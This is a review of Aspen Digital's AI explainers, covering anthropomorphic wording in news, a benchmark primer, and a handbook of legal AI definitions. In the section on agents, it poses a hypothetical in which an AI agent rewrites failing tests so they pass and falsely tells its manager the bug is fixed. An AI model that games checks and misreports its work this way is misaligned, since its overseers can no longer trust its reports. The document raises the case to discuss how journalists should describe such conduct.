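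Supporters of the rule against personifying language argue that such language shifts blame from people to software and makes software seem more capable than it is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. Talk of the car's poor judgment distracts from the developers, the company and the operators, and a company could exploit this by blaming its AI "agent". Petersen and Almor (2025) note in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* that some companies have already tried to argue that they aren't legally responsible for information from their AI systems.

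Researchers have tested the effect on readers several times, and the results are weaker than most style advice would lead one to expect.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows the clearest effect of wording. A portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 as the work of an algorithm inspired the study. Participants read a story about an AI artwork that described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. Those who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less so, but they also held the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible.

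Petersen and Almor had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose bad medical advice put several people in the hospital and left one dead. In one version, the chatbot "made an error". In the other, the wording treated it as the company's instrument. On a scale of 1 to 100, the company's average blame was 72 in the first version and 69 in the second, while the AI's was 50 and 49. A regression that accounted for the students' experience with AI found that the first version reduced the responsibility they assigned to the company and, among students with little experience, raised the responsibility they assigned to the AI. Both results are best treated as tentative, because they were barely statistically significant and the company's raw averages differ slightly in the opposite direction.

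Wording also made little overall difference to trust in a study by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They showed 954 people pairs of invented products, one with a personifying description and one without. The 640 participants who were asked which product they would trust for their own use chose the personified one 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a gap that could easily be chance. Answers about which product would work better for its users in general were just as evenly split. Participants chose the personified version more often for some products, such as personal assistants. In their comments, many said they had picked whichever product would do less damage if it failed.

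*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to ordinary news reading. Most of its 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. The anthropomorphic version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The study compared changes in readers' views on 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the replacement of workers. The pooled data favored little or no effect of wording on twelve measures and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group read articles about AI's dangers and afterward had a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. One sitting can therefore change some views, but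 the content of the articles seems to matter more than anthropomorphic wording.

Hou and colleagues rightly caution that years of such language could have an effect that a one-session study can't detect. But people seem fairly good at keeping companies in mind when they assign responsibility. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who saw the AI as a leading cause of harm still held its developers responsible.

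A better defense of the rule doesn't depend on readers' psychology. "An algorithm fired 500 workers" leaves out who made the decision, and a news story should include that information even if every reader could guess it.

### When nobody wanted the result

Aaron Sankin of The Markup, one of the 2023 winners, summed up the view behind the formula when he told Aspen Digital (2024) that "AI systems are simply tools." This view is harder to apply to AI agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a bug. The agent fails, rewrites the automated tests so that they pass, and tells the manager that the bug is gone. "The company used an AI agent to rewrite its tests" follows the formula, but it is misleading because it implies that somebody at the company wanted the tests rewritten.

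Here the agent should be the subject, as in "An AI agent that the company had assigned to fix a bug rewrote the tests instead and reported success." The sentence still mentions the company, and readers can see that nobody there chose the outcome. Wei did much the same at the webinar, with an example in which professors use software to flag AI-written essays, but the software "almost always flags" the work of students who speak English as a second language. It seems better to make people the subject for what they meant to do, and software the subject for what it did unexpectedly, than to always put people first.

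It is harder to say whether the reporter should add that the agent "deceived" the manager. The word conveys that the altered tests and the false message both served to hide the failure, a connection that a list of outputs can miss. Petersen and Almor describe theories in which treating a system as if it had goals is a way of predicting what it will do, which is useful when an agent takes dozens of steps unsupervised. But "deceived" also suggests intent, which a record of the agent's actions may not establish. The reporter could describe the actions first and use "deceived" only with an explanation of what it means here. "Planned" is easier to justify because an agent often lists its steps before carrying them out, and the reporter can quote the list.

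Some of the verbs are hardly worth banning. Programmers have long said that a program writes a file to disk without concluding that the program has a mind. Critics of hype use such verbs too. Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "software that learns patterns from data", and a model sentence in *AI 101* has patients "asking" ChatGPT about their medical conditions. Inie and colleagues would count "asking" as personification, because it treats the software as a partner in conversation.

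### Evidence of use

In a review of 2024, Aspen Digital (2025) reported that its primers were still spreading to nonprofit blogs, academic articles on journalism, Spanish-language news outlets, classrooms, Congress, and creative, religious and activist groups. This is plausible for free material on a popular subject, but it named none of the blogs, articles or outlets and gave no figures for readers or downloads.

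The more specific claims in the same retrospective are about other materials. SUNY Broome Community College, in New York State, recommended Aspen Digital's separate lesson plan for teachers on interpreting AI in the news. The FTC, Quill and the ACLU's chief technology officer mentioned the Hall of Fame favorably. The FTC and the ACLU both had winning entries, as did Quill if this is Quill.org, so the mentions were partly self-promotion.

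Even a long list of citations would show only that people found the primers worth sharing, not that the primers changed reporting. Cavello's hope of seeing less personifying language in the news is difficult to check because some stories merely happen to follow the advice. Aspen Digital held up The Markup's work as a model, for example, but The Markup had adopted the rule on its own. The wider signs are not encouraging either. In 2024, Inie and colleagues wrote that personifying language appeared to be increasing in news coverage, and in 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation still saw a need, in its *AI Literacy & Communication*, for clearer guidelines on how journalists should explain AI.

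A direct test would take fairly little work. Hou and colleagues used a language model to count personifying phrases in their participants' writing, and checked the counts by hand. Someone could do the same for stories published before and after June 2023 by the 28 publications that sent people to Aspen Digital's dinners, and compare them with stories from similar publications that didn't. The 2026 award offers another way to test the advice, because entrants had the rubric and a cash prize to aim for, and their later stories will be easy to find.

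## Materials for legislators and their staff, 2024 to 2026

The best public evidence that the 2023 primers reached Congress comes from an April 2024 conference in Bellagio, Italy, where 22 members of Congress, from both parties and both chambers, spent three days discussing AI with outside experts. The conference report, Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reprints *AI 101* and *Intro to Generative AI* as introductory readings, and its summary cites *AI 101* on what the term AI means.

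The Aspen Institute Congressional Program, a separate part of the institute from Aspen Digital, hosted this event. The speakers at the first session, "Artificial Intelligence 101", were Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study. Neither of them made the primer. Schiller was the only listed speaker from Aspen Digital, in a session on deepfakes and elections the next day.

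Nothing in the report shows whether the members read the primers. Any who did would have seen the mistaken definition of accuracy, which the report reprints uncorrected. More than half of the twelve expert speakers worked for companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, which was an odd match for primers that grew partly out of frustration with company spokespeople. One recommendation from the discussions was that "Congress itself needs to be more educated on AI". Aspen Digital's next two publications address that need more directly.

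### How to read a benchmark score

A benchmark is usually a set of prompts with expected answers. Developers run a model on the prompts and count how many outputs match. *Benchmarks 101* gives the examples of finding breast cancer in MRI scans, solving problems from high school math competitions, and answering Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions from many disciplines.

Benchmarks also influence what researchers build. Once a field agrees on a test, researchers can compare methods quickly, and popular tests affect which projects get funded and which papers get published. Aspen Digital's example is a long-running contest that inspired AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The organizers give teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and judges compare the teams' predictions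 with the measurements. But researchers may neglect whatever the popular tests leave out. Aspen Digital points out that AI researchers have mostly chosen the targets themselves, and it wants the public's priorities to count for more.

The primer suggests three questions to ask about a score:

1. What does the benchmark measure? Sample problems often settle this. One chemistry benchmark might test predictions about chemical models and another might be a quiz on lab safety.
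2. Why and how did people make it? Companies, universities and government labs have different incentives, and companies increasingly use scores in marketing.
3. What are its limits? Developers can run a benchmark before anyone uses the product, so the score can't show how people will use it or what will happen over time.

According to Aspen Digital, benchmarks fail in three main ways: the data is bad, the test is a poor measure of the ability, or people read too much into the result. As an example of bad data, it says that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had wrong or unsupportable answers. The figure comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, which estimated in July 2025 that 29% of the official answers in those subjects conflicted with published research. The primer doesn't mention that FutureHouse looked only at questions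 without images.

An error rate that high lowers the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 30 of 100 official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 70%. A score of 85% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match at least 15 of the mistakes. This could happen if the developers trained the model on text containing the answers. *Benchmarks 101* doesn't discuss this problem, usually called contamination. That is a serious gap, because anyone can download many popular benchmarks, including the math benchmark in the primer.

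The primer rightly warns against reading too much into benchmark scores, but one of its two medical examples is weaker than the other. Aspen Digital suggests that early benchmark results in radiology may have discouraged people from entering the field and worsened a shortage of radiologists. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from everything else that affects a career choice. The evidence on skin cancer is more direct. Models that scored well on a widely used image collection did much worse on darker skin when researchers tested them on a benchmark that reports results by skin tone.

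Aspen Digital also compares AI systems to a calculator, which is good at arithmetic without being smarter than a person. The comparison works for a single benchmark score, but it is not a reason to dismiss good results across many unrelated benchmarks, which a calculator could not produce.

### Why the editors thought definitions had become urgent

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes twelve legal definitions of AI and related terms, with a different contributor analyzing each. The print edition came out in March 2026. In their introductory chapters, Garcia and Tursman write that legislative staff often reuse definitions from older laws with very different goals, and can easily miss the assumptions that come with them.

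The editors base their case for urgency on a Supreme Court ruling. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret such laws themselves. Garcia and Tursman conclude that policymakers must get definitions right in the statute because they "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

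This goes too far, because the Court recognized in the same ruling that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Courts no longer defer to an agency's definition when Congress leaves a term vague without saying who should define it. So a congressional aide still has two good options: writing a careful definition or stating clearly that an agency will write one. The handbook includes a state-level example of the second option. California told its privacy agency to regulate automated decisionmaking technology without defining the term, and the agency finalized a definition in 2025.

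Each entry starts with where the definition comes from, its dates, its current status and who enforces it. The entry quotes the definition alongside any older one it is based on. The contributor then explains why drafters wrote the definition, what it includes and excludes, and how others have used or criticized it. Contributors also discuss companion terms such as "high-risk system", which often determine who has to comply.

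### The four lineages

The editors sort definitions into lineages, or families that descend from one original text. Adams and colleagues cover four:

- "Artificial intelligence" comes from the US defense authorization act passed in 2018. It has five alternative parts, including systems that can "learn from experience" and techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task".
- "AI system" comes from a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. It means a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". In a later revision, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its objectives may be "explicit or implicit".
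- "Automated decision system" comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019. It means a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". The 2022 version covers anything that uses computation to produce a result that "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment".
- "General-purpose AI model" comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It means a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

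The family tree of definitions is useful because it shows what each one was for. In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Dalton explains that the Pentagon needed a broad definition to coordinate its AI programs and justify their budgets. The same breadth causes problems in a regulation, because companies need to know whether they are breaking the law. Federal agencies still cite the 2018 definition. Nathan Walker, another contributor, calls it incorrect because in 2020 Congress passed a newer one based on the OECD's. "Incorrect" is a little harsh, since Walker notes that Congress referred back to the 2018 wording in a 2022 law.

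The tree also contains two mistakes. Tursman dates the first definition of AI in Congress to the 2018 defense act, but a bill from December 2017, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, already contained most of the same wording. The entry on the OECD's 2019 text lists the EU's AI Act among the laws that used it, although the final act follows the revised version. A drafter relying on the book to trace a phrase to its source would get the source wrong in both cases, though the mistakes don't affect what the definitions mean.

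### Three hiring tools under the definitions

An employer that receives 500 job applications could rank them in three ways. A fixed-rule program gives ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience. A machine-learning program scores each résumé using patterns in the records of past hires. Or a recruiter pastes the résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking.

| Definition | Fixed rules | Machine learning | General chatbot |
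|---|---|---|---|
| Defense act, 2018 | Uncertain | Yes | Almost certainly |
| OECD, 2019 | Probably | Yes | Yes, when it ranks people |
| OECD, revised | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2022 | Yes, if the score is a basis for the decision | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU general-purpose model | No | No, if built only for this task | Very likely, for the model underneath |

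The fixed-rule program is the hardest to classify under the act. Dalton thinks the phrase about approximating a cognitive task is vague enough that it could arguably include rule-based systems. An employer's lawyer would answer that adding up points is arithmetic, and the act has no threshold to settle the argument.

Two contributors to the handbook by Adams and colleagues disagree about whether the revised OECD wording covers rule-based programs. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that such programs don't "infer" in either the everyday or technical sense. Rumman Chowdhury, writing about Colorado's nearly identical definition, includes them. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act supports Mitchell, because it excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote. But Mitchell also thinks the OECD definition covers traditional weather forecasting,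 which calculates from physics equations. If those calculations count as inferring, it is hard to see why adding up points for a degree doesn't.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would apply almost regardless of the technique a system uses. Cavello, who wrote the entry on the 2022 version, accepts the common complaint that it would cover a spreadsheet, but replies that spreadsheets can be very consequential when people use them to make important decisions. The 2022 drafters dropped the phrase "that impacts consumers", which had left room to argue about whether a job applicant is a consumer. The bill would apply only to companies above a certain size and only to critical decisions, including those about employment.

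The EU definition covers models, while a chatbot is a product built around one. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions, so a small chatbot could be a borderline case. Experts at Bellagio had objected to a similar threshold in a US executive order because models trained with less computing power can also do harm. The machine-learning résumé scorer would still be regulated in the EU if it fell outside this definition, because the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

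This last lineage exists because AI systems can now take in and produce so many kinds of information that developers struggle to predict how people will use them. Tursman compares the change to moving from a calculator to a general-purpose computer. This description is much better than the one in the 2023 primer, which Tursman also worked on. That primer calls the tools on the market specialized.

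In the closing chapter, Garcia suggests that drafters who can't find a suitable definition consider doing without one. AI often makes an old harm cheaper, larger or harder to see, and a law can address the harm directly. A ban on discriminatory hiring covers all three tools in the example, and also a manager who uses a paper checklist. Garcia also warns that technical categories become outdated. Early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, so data networks were hard to classify when they arrived.

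This is good advice for hiring, lending or housing, but it is less helpful for laws about preparing for harms that haven't happened yet. A legislature that wants developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans has to say which models it means. Garcia allows for such cases and says definitions are often unavoidable.

### The March 2026 panel

Aspen Digital launched the print edition with a panel on Capitol Hill, which its project page describes as being for congressional staff. According to Aspen Digital, participants came from 11 congressional offices and committees, as well as from the Congressional Research Service and the Library of Congress. The three panelists debated texts that they had analyzed for the handbook:

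- Mark Dalton of R Street, a free-market think tank, had written about the defense act.
- Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had written about SB-53, a California law on transparency from developers of the most advanced models.
- Cavello had written about the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

Garcia moderated. None of the three texts derived from the OECD's work, a notable gap because Congress used the OECD's wording in its 2020 law.

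Aspen Digital thanks Senator Wyden's office as the event's sponsor. Wyden is also the lead Senate sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019 and most recently in June 2025. Cavello used to advise Wyden on subjects including algorithmic accountability, and Bogen's organization endorsed the 2022 version of the bill. Fathom, a nonprofit, supported the panel and funded the handbook with Siegel Family Endowment. Fathom has its own legislative proposal, under which governments would license independent organizations to verify AI systems.

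Aspen Digital discloses the sponsor, the funders and Cavello's past job. A sponsoring office may do little more than arrange a room, and Dalton brought a different political outlook to the panel. Still, Cavello's entry in the handbook by Adams and colleagues reads like the work of a supporter. It names 15 organizations that endorsed the bill and gives its critics one sentence. The suggested reading includes a critical paper, but also Cavello's own post, "Why I'm (Still) Hyped About the Algorithmic Accountability Act". Cavello does raise a real weakness in the bill, which never defines "decision" and so might need revising to cover AI agents. If the entry had mentioned Cavello's work for Wyden, readers could have taken it into account without turning to the biographies.

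### Reach and evidence of use

Stanford University's annual course for congressional staff is much larger than a single panel. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three days of teaching in August, with 15 numbered sessions on subjects from computer chips to AI agents. Staff also visited a robotics center and a national laboratory, and the program included a dinner discussion with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

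The handbook has some advantages over a course. An aide can open it when a draft bill arrives, without flying to California, and it doesn't depend on executives with products to sell. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* says company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by Congress's lack of technical staff, and quotes a policy analyst who warns that Nvidia's views on chip sales reflect its revenue strategy.

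It is unclear whether aides open the handbook. On its pages about the project, Aspen Digital doesn't name any bill or office that has used it, and attendance at a panel shows interest at most. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's notice, *Aspen Digital’s Defining Technologies of Our Time*, isn't independent evidence of use because Walker is the lab's principal investigator.

Future bills could provide better evidence of the handbook's influence. A familiar definition would prove little, because drafters were copying these texts long before the handbook existed. But Walker's entry proposes a new federal definition with the unusual phrase "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", and if that phrase turned up in a bill, the handbook would be a likely source. One place to look is the nearly 270-page draft framework that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, according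 to Transformer. Tursman used to advise Trahan.
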